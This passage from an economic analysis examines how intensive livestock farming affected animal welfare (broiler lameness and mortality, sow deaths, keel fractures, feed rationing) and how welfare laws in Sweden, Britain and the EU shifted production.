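Pig farms have also had thin margins. USDA's measure of total cost includes what the family's labor and capital could have earned elsewhere, so a farm that exactly covers it only matches those alternatives. Gillespie and colleagues estimate that the average farm covered this cost in only 13 of the 27 years from 1998 to 2024. There is therefore little sign of lasting rent in raising pigs.

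The average farm covered its operating costs, such as feed, young pigs and hired labor, in all 27 years. But in eight of those years it didn't earn enough to also pay for its buildings and equipment. A farm can survive several years like that by putting off repairs and replacements, which helps explain why selection among farms can take decades.

Prices can also collapse within months. In the decade before 1998, annual average pig prices ranged from $39.90 to $53.70 per hundredweight. In December 1998 the price fell to $15, so a 250-pound pig sold for $37.50. An independent farmer who had borrowed to give each pig more room would have had to repay the loan from such sales. By July 2014 the price had reached $93.30.

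Contract growers avoid most of this risk because they don't own the pigs, although a contractor may stop sending them animals when demand is weak. Between 2002 and 2007, large contract farms closed less often than similar independent ones. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the contract share of production rose from 40% in 1998 to 58% in 2004. The price collapse may have encouraged this rise, but it can't have started the trend, since the share had already risen from 5% to 40% in the six years before 1998.

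### Who gained from cheaper pigs

Farms did not keep most of the savings. McBride and Key compare average inflation-adjusted prices in 1992–94 and 2007–09. The price of feed, labor and other inputs rose by about a third, yet the price farms received for pigs fell by 28%. They attribute the difference mainly to higher productivity on farms.

Wholesale pork prices followed farm prices down, so the packing plants seem to have passed on much of the saving. Real retail prices stayed roughly flat. Pigs make up only about a third of the cost of retail pork, so a 28% drop in pig prices would have lowered the retail price by around 9% even if shops had passed it all on. McBride and Key suggest that rising costs in shops and more processing offset this reduction. They think consumers still gained, because pork would otherwise have become more expensive.

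Exporters and foreign customers gained more visibly. American companies exported 420 million pounds of pork in 1992 and 7.3 billion pounds in 2020, according to Davis and colleagues. The value of these exports rose from $532 million to $7.7 billion.

MacDonald links rapid productivity growth in chicken production between 1960 and 1995 to falling real retail prices. When growers improve, integrators gain first, because the tournament leaves growers' average pay unchanged. How much of the gain integrators keep depends on how hard they compete to sell the meat.

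### Did concentration leave more money for animals?

Fewer and larger companies might compete less and earn rents, which Shleifer argued would let decent owners pay for better conduct. MacDonald saw little reason in 2014 to think that chicken companies had much power over buyers. The four largest produced 57% of the country's chicken, but fourteen others ran at least two plants each. The companies sold similar products, and supermarkets could easily switch suppliers.

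In 2023 the US government sued Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collects confidential figures from meat processors and sends them detailed reports comparing their prices, output and costs. According to Agri-Pulse, the original complaint alleged that processors used these reports to limit production and raise prices, which Agri Stats denied. The government also said that restaurants and grocers could not see the data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

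The case was due for trial in May 2026, but the two sides settled that month. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) reports that the agreement would limit what Agri Stats can collect and require it to offer its data to meat buyers as well. The government filed the proposed judgment on May 15 and published it for the usual antitrust review in June (Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026)). The judgment needed a judge's approval to take effect.

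Buyers had brought their own cases. In March 2026, Agri Stats agreed to settle the broiler and turkey cases without paying money, according to Western Ag Network's *Agri Stats Reaches Landmark Settlements in Chicken, Pork and Turkey Cases* (2026). It has also settled a pork case. In August, after ten years of litigation, consumers asked a court for final approval of their chicken settlement with the company. Martin (2026) reports in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* that, according to the consumers' lawyers, the wider case will return hundreds of millions of dollars to consumers. A judge gave final approval to a $48 million settlement between Tyson and businesses that had bought pork indirectly (Law360's *Tyson, Pork Buyers Get Final OK For $48M Pork Price-Fix Deal*).

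These settlements don't prove that the companies fixed prices. If the companies did fix prices, they had extra money that they could have spent on animals. It isn't known whether they spent any of it that way, and the antitrust claims don't settle the question because they concern competition and what buyers paid. The model in the previous section gives a reason to doubt it, because a company that faces less competition still saves money by cutting care that earns nothing. The exchange of data may even have encouraged such cuts, since a manager who learns that rivals spend less per pound knows where to look for savings, whether or not the companies also hold prices up.

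Integrators have clearer power over the growers they hire. In 2011, 22% of growers had only one integrator in their area and another 30% had two. Nearly half of those with two said they could not switch. MacDonald cites an analysis of 2006 data in which growers with a single integrator nearby earned fees about 8% lower than those with four or more. For an average farm with three or four houses in 2011, 8% of the fees would have been about $11,000 a year, or more than a fifth of its net income. The integrator keeps that money, which leaves less to spend for the grower who maintains the shed and walks through it every day.

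The Justice Department acted on this concern in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley. When Tyson sold its chicken operation there to George's Foods in 2011, only two integrators remained. The department sued, then accepted the sale on condition that George's upgrade the plant to process many more birds. The company would then need more growers and have less reason to hold down their fees.

Local concentration may help the birds in one way. New growers in areas with a single integrator had contracts that averaged seven years, compared with about two and a half years in areas with more than three. Companies seem to offer longer contracts because new growers and their banks know how hard it would be to leave. A seven-year contract makes it safer for a grower to borrow for better ventilation, although many broiler contracts don't specify how many flocks the company will send.

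## What intensification did to the animals

If companies keep up the care that pays for itself, deaths should have fallen as production intensified. Deaths among American chickens did fall for most of the twentieth century. The record is worse for other parts of the animals' lives, which had less effect on profit.

### Deaths among chickens

The share of American broilers that died before slaughter fell from 18% in 1925 to 3.7% in 2013, according to the National Chicken Council, a trade association (*1925 to Present*, 2022). Part of the fall came from shorter lives, because birds now reach market weight in less than half the time. Dividing deaths by days of life corrects for most of this difference in lifespan.

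| Year | Age at slaughter (days) | Died before slaughter | Deaths per day of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 112 | 18% | 0.161% |
| 1960 | 63 | 6% | 0.095% |
| 1985 | 49 | 5% | 0.102% |
| 2013 | 47 | 3.7% | 0.079% |
| 2024 | 47.4 | 5.93% | 0.125% |

Most of the improvement came before 1960, and the daily death rate was higher in 2024 than in 1960. Chicks are most fragile in their first week, so a shorter life raises the daily death rate somewhat. But the age at slaughter has hardly changed since 2013, so it can't explain the rise since then. Petfood Industry's *Slumping livability restrains US broiler industry growth* compares birds slaughtered with chicks hatched and also dates the end of steady progress to the 1980s. It attributes the low survival rate of 93.6% in early 2024 to disease.

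Chicken companies still spend heavily on their birds' health. *How Continuous Incremental Advances in Broiler Performance Have Affected Costs of Production* (Donohue, 2025), a talk to poultry veterinarians, reports that the industry's spending on vaccines and medicines rose from $397 million in 2015 to $518 million in 2023. Spending per pound of live chicken rose about 13%, less than general inflation over those years.

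The same talk gives an example of how quickly breeding companies act when a disease costs them money. In 1996 and 1997 a leukosis virus became more harmful, and the average death rate among breeding hens rose from 14% to over 18%. The companies blood-tested the flocks from which all their other birds descend and removed every infected bird. The death rate among young breeding stock was back to normal by 2002.

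Breeding for growth doesn't seem to have helped birds survive. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) compares a strain preserved from 1957 with a commercial broiler from 2001. Few birds of either kind died, but the old strain's death rate was about half the modern one's. The long fall in deaths therefore probably came from vaccines, better feed, heating and hygiene.

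Laying hens gained more than broilers. *Comparison of the environmental footprint of the egg industry* (Pelletier, Ibarburu and Xin, 2014) puts annual deaths in American laying flocks at 15.8% in 1960 and 6.7% in 2010. Deaths among hens too young to lay fell from 11.7% to 3.5%, and yearly output rose from 216 to 275 eggs a hen. The 2010 figures come from companies that volunteered data on a third of the country's hens, so the national averages may have been worse.

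### Parasites and predators

Indoor housing also keeps animals away from soil, rats and hawks. *Ascaridia galli* reports that the common roundworm of chickens was rarer when hens lived in battery cages, which kept them away from their droppings. The worm became more common after Swedish farms moved hens onto litter, although the paper still describes the move as good for the hens' welfare.

Outdoor hens also face predators. Bestman and Bikker-Ouwejan (2020), in *Predation in Organic and Free-Range Egg Production*, surveyed 27 Dutch farms that had lost hens to predators. Predators killed an estimated 3.7% of the hens in a laying period, and disease killed 8.1%. Farms without predators were not in the sample, so the average loss to predators across all Dutch free-range flocks would be lower.

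The parasite with the best long-term records is Trichinella, a worm that people can catch from undercooked pork. *Trichinella Outbreaks on Pig Farms in Poland in 2012–2020* reports that 0.55% of Polish pigs were infected in 1947–56 and 0.000088% in 2012–20. It lists intensive breeding, industrial feed and an end to feeding pigs slaughter waste among the causes. In 2021, EU inspectors found the worm in 120 of more than 216 million pigs, none from farms with controlled housing (*Scheme of Effective Epidemiological Investigations in Trichinella Outbreaks on Pig Farms* breaks down the cases). Gamble, Hill and colleagues (2024) found none in 3.2 million American samples in *Surveillance for Trichinella infection in U.S. pigs raised under controlled management*.

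Infected pigs rarely look ill, so most of this benefit went to people who eat pork. It is productive care, but we can learn little from it about how the pigs felt.

### Changing the chicken to suit the barn

A company can raise output by improving the barn or by breeding a different animal. University of Alberta researchers measured the effect of breeding by raising three strains of chicken on the same feed. Nobody had selected the first two for growth since 1957 and 1978, respectively, and the third was a commercial broiler from 2005. At 56 days, the strains averaged 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. The modern birds stood with their legs farther apart and held their heads closer to their bodies, probably to balance a heavier breast.

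Better feed explains only a small part of such differences. In the 2003 experiment, the 2001 broiler reached 2,126 grams at 42 days on feed typical of 1957, while the 1957 strain reached only 578 grams on modern feed.

Breeders also changed the bird's proportions, because breast meat sells for more. The largest breast muscle makes up about 9% of a five-week-old bird's weight in a strain unselected since the 1950s, and nearly 18% in a modern one, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, a review from April 2026. The extra muscle needs oxygen, so more blood has to flow through the lungs. In susceptible birds, the lungs' blood vessels may be too small for the extra flow, which overloads the heart, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a review from September 2026. The review also warns against concluding that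 fast growth inevitably causes heart failure.

The effects of breeding stay with an animal even when its living conditions improve. A broiler given twice the room still has the same legs, heart and appetite. Farmers also cannot easily buy a sturdier kind. Donohue lists 25 independent broiler breeding companies in the 1970s and 1980s and says there are now two.

A slower-growing bird would also cost more to feed. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models one that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, about three weeks longer than a current broiler. It would need 27% more feed energy because it has to stay alive for those extra weeks. Since feed is roughly two-thirds of the cost of producing chicken, the meat would cost about 18% more to produce, not counting the longer use of the barn. Few companies could absorb that cost unless a buyer required slower-growing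 birds and paid more for them.

The same model suggests the pressure for faster growth may ease, because even at the apparent biological limit, a broiler would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's and use 8% less feed energy.

### Lame broilers

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest survey described here of how broilers walk. Trained veterinarians visited 176 flocks from five companies that together produced over half of Britain's chicken. About three days before slaughter, they watched at least 250 birds in each flock and scored each bird's walk from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand).

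They gave 27.6% of the birds a score of 3 or worse, and 3.3% could barely walk or couldn't stand. Birds at 3 and above may well be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame birds chose feed containing a painkiller, and others in which lame birds walked better after treatment. The true British figure was probably higher than 27.6%, because two large companies declined to take part and the survey included relatively few of the older, heavier birds.

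Most of what helped the birds' legs also slowed their growth. The average walking score improved by 0.079 points with each extra hour of darkness a day, when birds eat less or stop eating. Birds also tended to walk better when their feed included whole wheat or broken pellets, probably for the same reason. The score worsened by 0.048 points with each extra day of age. Knowles and colleagues expected most of the possible remedies to reduce production, which would mean that this care doesn't pay for itself. Extra antibiotic treatment was an exception, as it probably controlled infections that also damage legs.

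The companies differed greatly, however. At one of them, 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit, compared with 22.7% to 29.7% at the other four. That company sold chicken in the same country as its rivals and was still in business. Either its methods cost little, or some other advantage paid for them. The survey doesn't include the companies' costs, so we can't tell which.

No comparable survey exists from the 1950s, so the case that legs got worse over time rests mainly on comparisons between fast- and slow-growing breeds, which don't all agree. In August 2026, Danish researchers reported in *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* that more than 10% of the broilers that had died or been killed by farmers had leg disorders, with no significant difference between types of production. But they examined dead birds, and most of the lame birds in the British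 survey were alive and about to go to slaughter.

### Why crowding pays

A barn has a fixed floor area, and the company decides how many birds share it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bird earns the company 30 cents at 14 birds per square meter, but only 25 cents at 18 because crowded birds grow more slowly and die more often. The barn makes $4.20 per square meter at the lower density and $4.50 at the higher one. The four added birds bring in $1.00, while the other 14 together earn 70 cents less.

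If earnings fall by 1.25 cents a bird for every bird added, the barn earns most at 19 birds per square meter.

| Birds per square meter | Earnings per bird | Earnings per square meter |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 cents | $4.20 |
| 16 | 27.5 cents | $4.40 |
| 18 | 25 cents | $4.50 |
| 19 | 23.75 cents | $4.51 |
| 20 | 22.5 cents | $4.50 |
| 22 | 20 cents | $4.40 |

So the barn earns most when each bird does worse than it would with more room. A manager may see the slower growth and extra deaths, know what causes them, and still lose money by thinning the flock. Floor space is a form of care, and providing more of it costs the company the profit from the birds that could have stood there. But crowding is profitable only up to a point. In the example, it reduces the company's profit at 22 birds.

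Knowles and colleagues also note that stocking a house more densely raises profit up to a point. They found that each extra kilogram of bird per square meter worsened the average walking score by 0.013 points. If a bird weighs 2.2 kilograms, going from 14 to 18 birds per square meter would add 8.8 kilograms and worsen the score by about 0.11. That is less than half the difference they found between flocks of the two main breeds. Extra room would therefore help broilers' legs only a little. It would benefit the birds more by letting them walk about, stretch and rest without neighbors climbing over them.

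### Hunger in the parent flocks

The parents of broilers have the same appetite and capacity for growth as their offspring, but they live for 60 to 70 weeks. If they eat as much as they want, they become obese, and their legs, hearts and fertility suffer. Farms therefore ration their feed. *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* (Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2014) puts the ration at about a third of what the birds would choose to eat. During rearing it may be only 20–25%, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, a 2026 European Food Safety Authority report that compares turkeys with chickens. Some farms feed the birds only on alternate days, as *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* explains.

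Hunger is hard to test because the sight of food can make a bird more eager to eat. Dixon and colleagues avoided this by placing a platform across water from the birds and covering it with wood shavings but no food. The birds on rationed feed still crossed the water to forage there.

Rationing is profitable because it keeps the hens alive and laying, but it also keeps them hungry. A better barn can't remove this conflict, which is most severe in the fastest-growing breeds, according to *Welfare of broilers on farm*. Researchers have tried to ease it by adding fiber to the feed, so that birds can eat more without taking in much more energy, as in the October 2025 trial *Impact of feeding a high fiber diet and roughage*. A slower-growing breed would be the more complete remedy, but its chicks would cost more to feed.

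### Broken bones in laying hens

A hen's keel is the ridge of breastbone that anchors her flight muscles. In many flocks, most hens have broken it by the end of their laying lives. *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens* found fractures in 34.8% of hens X-rayed at 35 weeks, 52.7% at 51 weeks and 62.2% at 72 weeks.

Hens with more freedom to move tend to have more fractures. An earlier British survey of 67 flocks found fractures in 36% of hens in enriched cages and 86% in a free-range system with high perches. *Keel Bone Damage in Commercial Laying Hen Hybrids* (Abdallah, Kursun and Baylan, 2025) also reports more damage outside cages, especially in aviaries with several tiers. But better design may help a good deal, since *Welfare issues and potential solutions for laying hens* reports a survey of organic flocks in which the share of hens with keel damage ranged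 from 3% to 88% across flocks.

Keel bone fractures are usually attributed to collisions with perches and tiers. *Pathological characterization of keel bone fractures in laying hens* disputes this because the damage did not look like the result of outside blows. Breeding probably contributes in either case. Laying takes large amounts of calcium, which can leave bones poorly mineralized. The red junglefowl, the modern hen's wild ancestor, had far fewer fractures in a pilot study cited by *A Descriptive Study of Keel Bone Fractures in Hens and Roosters*. Moving a hen with weak bones out of a cage gives her more room, but she still has weak bones.

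Profit explains only part of this. Abdallah and colleagues report that injured hens may eat less, lay fewer eggs and produce poorer shells, so a farm would gain something by preventing fractures. Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen (2021), in *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens*, point out that nobody had yet identified a specific cause of the fractures, so some of the harm may persist because farmers don't know how to stop it.

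### Sows that die younger

A gestation crate saves the farm floor space, ensures that each sow gets her own ration and stops sows from injuring each other. Preventing injuries has some value to the sow as well. *Spatiotemporal trends of pelvic organ prolapse incidence in North American swine* (Aguirre Siliezar, Gómez Vázquez and colleagues, 2026) lists group pens and wounds from fighting among the recent contributors to sow deaths. More space and better-designed pens might prevent many of the fights, but they cost more than a crate.

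Sow deaths are the biggest exception to the idea that firms maintain care that prevents losses. Aguirre Siliezar and colleagues compiled figures showing that 5.68% of American sows died in 1997, 8.36% in 2013 and 14.73% in 2023. A combined figure for the United States and Canada was lower in 2024, at 12.51%, which could reflect an improvement or a change in which farms reported. On Spanish farms, deaths rose from about 8% in 2015 to 14–15% by 2024. *Field Study on Sow Mortality in 15 Belgian Pig Farms*, from June 2025, cites a rate of 3.6% on 14 Flemish farms in 1995–2001.

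*Herd-, sow-, parity- and service-level risk factors for sow mortality* (Huang, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a dead sow costs a farm $400 to $500. The American increase of nine percentage points in sow mortality would therefore cost about $41 a year for each sow in the herd. If an extra piglet were worth $45, a breed that produced one more piglet per sow each year would more than cover that loss, so a company could know the cost of every death and still choose the breed with more deaths.

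The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Identification of the genetic basis of sow pelvic organ prolapse* notes that sows' output and deaths rose together, and the Belgian study suggests that selection for large litters can make sows less robust. Huang and colleagues analyzed the records of 106,351 sows on 16 Spanish farms. Over their lives, the sows that died had borne more piglets per litter, including more stillborn ones, than the sows they were compared with. But they had weaned fewer piglets, and their last litters were smaller. Disease and summer heat also kill sows, so larger litters are at most part of the cause.

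Prolapse, in which the womb, vagina or rectum slips out of the body, has become a common cause of death in sows. Aguirre Siliezar and colleagues found that it increased between 2019 and 2024 on more than 100 American and Canadian farms, all using pigs from one genetics company. In an antibiotic trial published in October 2026 (*Evaluation of vaginal ampicillin administration in late gestation sows*), 101 of 1,563 sows died, about 43% of them from prolapse, and the antibiotic made no difference to the death rate.

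### Disagreement over how to measure welfare

The longest records are of deaths and output. These are also a reasonable guide to some kinds of suffering, because sick animals tend to grow slowly or stop laying. By this standard, American laying hens were much better off in 2010 than in 1960. Broilers' welfare improved until about 2013 but has since declined, and sows are doing worse.

But output per barn can rise while each bird does worse, as in the crowding example. Output per animal is also misleading, because breeding has raised it so much that a modern broiler with painful legs easily outgrows a healthy bird of the 1957 strain.

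Researchers who study behavior instead look at what animals choose and how hard they will work for it, as Dixon and colleagues did. By this standard, a barren cage is bad even for a healthy hen, because she can't forage, perch or spread her wings properly. Conditions by this standard got worse as farms moved animals into cages and crates, and improved where laws banned that housing. The disagreement matters most for hens that leave cages, because they can do these things but also have more worms and fractures and are sometimes attacked by hawks.

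Estimates of time in pain try to put such harms on one scale by combining how many animals have a condition, how long it lasts and how much it hurts. In the X-ray study, for example, if fractures became steadily more common between examinations, the average hen had a fractured keel for about 19 of the 37 weeks between the first and last examinations. But if a fracture hurt for only six weeks, the fractures that appeared during that period would add less than two weeks of pain per hen. X-rays don't show pain, so the estimate depends heavily on a judgment about how long fractures keep hurting.

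Whether farm animals now spend more time in pain is uncertain for the same reason, and because nobody systematically surveyed lameness or broken keel bones in the 1950s. The answer also depends on whether the comparison is per animal or per pound of meat. By the National Chicken Council's figures, a pound of live broiler took 13.5 days of a bird's life in 1980 and 7.2 days in 2024. Each day would have to be almost twice as bad for a pound of chicken to involve more suffering than it did in 1980. But Americans now eat more than twice as much chicken per person, which cancels most or all of the reduction in days.

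## Welfare laws and the movement of production

A law can keep generous companies from losing business to their rivals by requiring the same care from every company it covers. But if neighboring countries have no such law, the whole national industry faces the same disadvantage against foreign producers that a generous company would otherwise face at home.

### Production rules and sales rules

A production rule is a welfare law that applies to producers inside a territory. For example, Sweden's ban on sow crates applies to pig farms in Sweden but not in Denmark. A sales rule applies to everything sold in a territory, wherever it was produced. Leakage is the movement of production to places with weaker rules.

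In the earlier chicken example, the cheapest producers spent 36 cents a bird on care and earned 10 cents a bird at a price of 274 cents. If one country requires 100 cents of care, the total cost there rises to 280 cents a bird. Under a production rule, foreign chicken still sells for 274 cents, so home producers lose 6 cents on each bird and shops buy more from abroad. Under a sales rule, foreign suppliers also have to spend 280 cents. The price can then rise to 290 cents, so every supplier earns 10 cents a bird as before and shoppers pay 16 cents more.

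A production rule protects animals raised domestically for export, but not animals raised abroad for import. A sales rule covers imports, but by itself it lets domestic farms apply a lower standard to animals they raise for export.

A sales rule can also fail without any farm moving. Suppose people in one state eat 10% of a country's eggs, and 15% of the country's hens already live outside cages. If the state bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, wholesalers can send it eggs from the existing cage-free hens and sell the rest elsewhere. The state's shops then comply with the ban without any hen leaving a cage.

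### When leakage cancels the gain

Let g be the improvement in each animal's life on the farms that stay and comply. Let d be how much worse an animal lives on a foreign farm than it would have lived at home before the law. If H animals remain at home and M animals live abroad because of the law, the total effect is

Hg − Md

This assumes that people eat as much meat as before. If foreign farms are no worse than home farms used to be, d is zero, and leakage can shrink the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. If foreign farms are worse, the law does net harm when M/H exceeds g/d.

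M is the difference between what home farms produce now and what they would have produced without the law. It is hard to estimate because a herd may shrink after a law for unrelated reasons.

### Sweden opens its border

In 1985 the children's author Astrid Lindgren joined a newspaper debate about how Swedish farms treated their animals, and the Animal Welfare Act followed in 1988. According to *Consumer Valuation Studies and Structural Modelling of the Pig industry* (Liljenstolpe, 2008), the act was officially a birthday present to her from the prime minister. Swedish farms may not keep sows in crates, even when they give birth, and must provide litter and leave pigs' tails intact. A 110-kilogram pig must have 1.02 square meters of floor, compared with 0.65 under the EU minimum in force since 2013.

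For the first few years, Swedish farmers had little foreign competition. Subsidies and import duties supported them, mainly so that the country could feed itself in a war (Wallgren and Gunnarsson, 2025, *On-farm testing of reduced animal welfare demands on productivity and welfare*). Sweden kept its welfare law when it joined the EU in 1995, but its farmers now had to compete with the rest of the single market. Production fell from 4.0 million pigs in 1994 to 2.6 million in 2010. Swedes ate about as much pork per person as before, so a growing share of it was imported.

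The table shows the leakage calculation for 2010, when 2.6 million pigs lived under the Swedish rules. The result depends on how much of the fall of 1.4 million pigs the law caused.

| Share of the fall caused by the law | Pigs raised abroad because of it | Total effect (millions) | Gain cancelled if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 million | 2.6g − 1.4d | 1.9g |
| Half | 0.7 million | 2.6g − 0.7d | 3.7g |
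| A quarter | 0.35 million | 2.6g − 0.35d | 7.4g |

For the law to have harmed pigs overall, even if it caused the whole fall in Swedish production, foreign farms would have to fall short of the old Swedish standard by nearly twice as much as the new standard exceeds it. That seems unlikely, because many farms elsewhere in Europe used the same crates and slatted floors that Swedish farms had given up. But if the law did cause the whole fall, only 65% of the pigs it could have helped were still in Sweden to benefit.

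### How much of the fall the law caused

The timing suggests that the law did not cause the fall by itself, since the fall came after the border opened. Wallgren and Gunnarsson report that most explanations involve higher costs than in competing countries. Some of these costs, such as those of larger buildings and a longer suckling period, came from the law, but Swedish labor was also expensive. The industry might well have shrunk after 1995 even with weaker welfare rules.

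Liljenstolpe tried to separate these causes with a model of the Swedish pork market, built on data from 1970 to 2004. She simulated a Sweden without the 1988 Act, the ban on antibiotic growth promoters or the extra space for nursing sows. In the simulation, pork supply was on average 1.5% higher and the price of Swedish pork 2.2% lower. In 2010 a difference of 1.5% would have been about 40,000 pigs, a tiny part of the fall.

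But this simulation leaves out a set of stricter directives from 1993. Their estimated effect was so large that including them gave unrealistic results. The 1.5% is therefore probably too low, but we can't tell from the model by how much.

Studies of trade between European countries have found that welfare rules affect exports more than imports. In *Societal Concerns*, a report from Sweden's AgriFood Economics Centre, Andersson (2011) examined three kinds of rule within the EU: bans on barren cages, limits on broiler density and bans on individual sow stalls. She found that none increased imports into the country that adopted it, though one of her statistical methods suggested that the cage and broiler rules reduced exports. She concluded that feed, followed by housing and labor, explained far more of the cost differences between countries than welfare rules did.

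In *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade* (2025), Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues studied pork trade among 13 European countries from 1991 to 2020. They looked at six issues, including sow housing, floor space and tail docking, and counted how many each country regulated substantially more strictly than the EU minimum each year. Each additional issue with stricter rules was associated with about 24% lower pork exports. Imports were about 10% higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

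A weak export industry might make strict rules easier to pass, so Ferguson and colleagues predicted each country's rules from the share of its people who belonged to animal rights groups in 1990. With this method, the estimated effect on exports was larger, and there was still no clear effect on imports. A third method, which tracked trade in the years around each rule change, showed a rise in imports from the fourth year, but the other two methods did not support it. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that many shoppers prefer domestic pork and keep buying it when it costs more.

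This evidence applies poorly to Sweden. Sweden exported little pork, and its imports grew while its herd shrank. It also had most of its strict rules before 1991, when the data begin, so a method that relies on changes over time can reveal little about their effect when the border opened. And because Sweden was stricter on nearly all six issues, even a 10% effect on imports from each could add up to a large total.

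So the law probably caused part of the fall, and joining the EU would probably have caused some of it anyway. None of these studies can show how much each contributed. The law's share seems more likely to be well below the whole, which makes the net gain to pigs larger than if the law had caused the entire fall.

### What Swedish farms gained from weaker standards

In 2012 the Swedish Pig Farmers Association asked the government to bring Sweden's pig welfare rules closer to the EU minimum. The Swedish Board of Agriculture responded by paying for a trial in which eleven commercial herds tried weaker standards during 2014. Researchers compared the results with those from the same herds in 2013. The organizations involved did not agree to publication in a scientific journal until a decade later, so Wallgren and Gunnarsson's paper appeared only in 2025.

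Earlier weaning raised output. The old rule required every piglet to stay with its mother for at least 28 days. Because sows in a group give birth over about a week, the average piglet stayed for 32 or 33 days. When three herds reduced the average to about 27 days, sows weaned an average of 27.8 piglets a year instead of 26.5, and piglet deaths did not rise significantly.

The other changes did less for the farms:

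- Crating sows for up to five days around birth did not save piglets.
- Confining them while they were in heat left them so dirty that this part of the trial ended early.
- Keeping 10% more pigs in the same space made no significant difference to their growth.
- One herd bought in young pigs from other farms and kept 480 in a unit instead of the permitted 400. Signs of pneumonia at slaughter rose from 2.3% to 8.3% of pigs, and the animals needed more feed for each kilogram they gained.

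The limit of 400 therefore looks like productive care, although the evidence comes from a single herd. The case is weaker for crates and floor space. The sows in the trial had pens of at least six square meters, so the farms could not save money by building smaller pens, which is a main reason to use crates. The Board kept the space rule partly because crowding had not improved productivity, but the trial measured productivity per pig. Crowding raises profit, as it does with broilers, by increasing the output of the whole building.

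The Board changed only the weaning rule. It let farms that met special conditions wean at an average of 28 days. Ferguson and colleagues date the end of the strict rule to 2017.

### Britain's ban on sow stalls

Britain banned gestation crates, known there as sow stalls, in 1999. For the next 14 years, British farmers competed with farmers in neighboring countries who could confine a sow for her whole pregnancy. The EU rule that followed in 2013 still allows stalls for the first four weeks after mating and the last week before birth.

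The British breeding herd fell from about 800,000 sows in the late 1990s to roughly half that number ten years later. The ban, which British farmers often blame for the decline, took effect around the same time as several other problems. Pig prices collapsed in many countries in 1998, and a strong pound made imports cheaper. Outbreaks of swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 then closed export markets.

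Group housing for pregnant sows has one of the clearest effects of the six issues Ferguson and colleagues studied. They estimate that countries with a stricter rule than the EU's exported about 40% less pork than they otherwise would have. Only four countries had such a rule, but Britain was one of them, so its ban probably did contribute to the decline. How much it contributed is as uncertain as in Sweden.

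For stalls alone, the leakage sum is more favorable than the fall in the herd suggests. Sows in foreign stalls were about as badly off as those in British stalls before 1999, so d was close to zero, and the ban still helped the several hundred thousand sows that remained in Britain. Leakage also became less harmful in 2013, when the foreign farms had to start keeping sows in groups for most of pregnancy. However, Wallgren and Gunnarsson note that not all countries have put this into practice.

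### Hens in the European Union

The EU can avoid some of these problems because its rules bind all the main competitors in a large market at once. It adopted the ban on barren cages in 1999 and gave farmers until 2012 to comply. Andersson concluded that new welfare rules would add little to most farmers' costs, but considered the cage ban a possible exception. The ban still allows enriched cages, which are larger and furnished. These held 135.2 million hens in 2025, or 34.5% of the EU flock.

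In 2018 campaigners launched End the Cage Age, a European citizens' initiative, which is a formal petition that the European Commission must answer. About 1.4 million people signed it. In 2021 the Commission said it would propose, by the end of 2023, a ban on cages for all the animals the petition covered. It missed that deadline. In February 2024 it told the organizers that it still intended to act but gave no new date, and they sued.

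They won on 25 November 2026. The judges held that the Commission must set a new timeline if it still intends to act, as summarized in the General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026). But they upheld the Commission's refusal to show the organizers its file on the initiative, which the organizers had requested after reports of lobbying by large farming interests, according to Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*.

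The judgment does not require a ban. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) notes that the Commission could satisfy the court by stating its intentions clearly, and warns that the Commission may now avoid promising dates when answering future petitions.

By then the Commission had already returned to cage reform. In March 2025 Olivér Várhelyi, the commissioner for health and animal welfare, promised to phase out cages one sector at a time (Agence Europe, *European Commission commits to presenting proposals by 2026 on gradual elimination*). The Commission's Livestock Strategy of July 2026 scheduled new rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of 2026, and for pigs by July 2027. It also promised equivalent welfare standards for imports, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice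 after “historic victory”* (2026), but left out the ducks and rabbits that the petition had covered. In November, the Commission's work programme for 2027 did not mention the revisions for hens, broilers and pigs.

A draft of the law on poultry leaked the same month. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports its main terms:

- New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect.
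- Existing cage farms would have 12 years, so until 2040 if the law took effect in 2028.
- Hatcheries would have to stop routinely killing male chicks within five years, or ten if they export chicks outside the EU.
- Imported poultry products would have to meet comparable welfare requirements.

The Commission was expected to present the proposal on 9 December 2026 and had not published it by 5 December. The draft could still change, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a final text. A laying hen usually lives for less than two years, so a farm could put at least six more flocks through its cages before a 12-year deadline. Britain plans to phase out enriched cages by 2032, but has not settled its rules either.

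Adding the import clause to a production rule would combine both kinds of rule. Andersson's report identifies likely problems with the clause. World Trade Organization rules limit how far a country can restrict imports because of how a product was made, and deciding whether two countries' farming laws are equivalent is difficult. She also warned that producers who simply want less competition could exploit looser trade rules, and that poor countries would probably lose from them.

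An import clause would address the smaller part of the problem for pork. Ferguson and colleagues report that imports from outside Europe made up less than 1% of the 13 countries' pork imports in 2020, while 42% of their pork exports left the EU. If stricter rules for all EU pig farms caused leakage, European farmers would probably lose sales outside Europe first, where a rule on European imports would not help them.

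### Proposition 12

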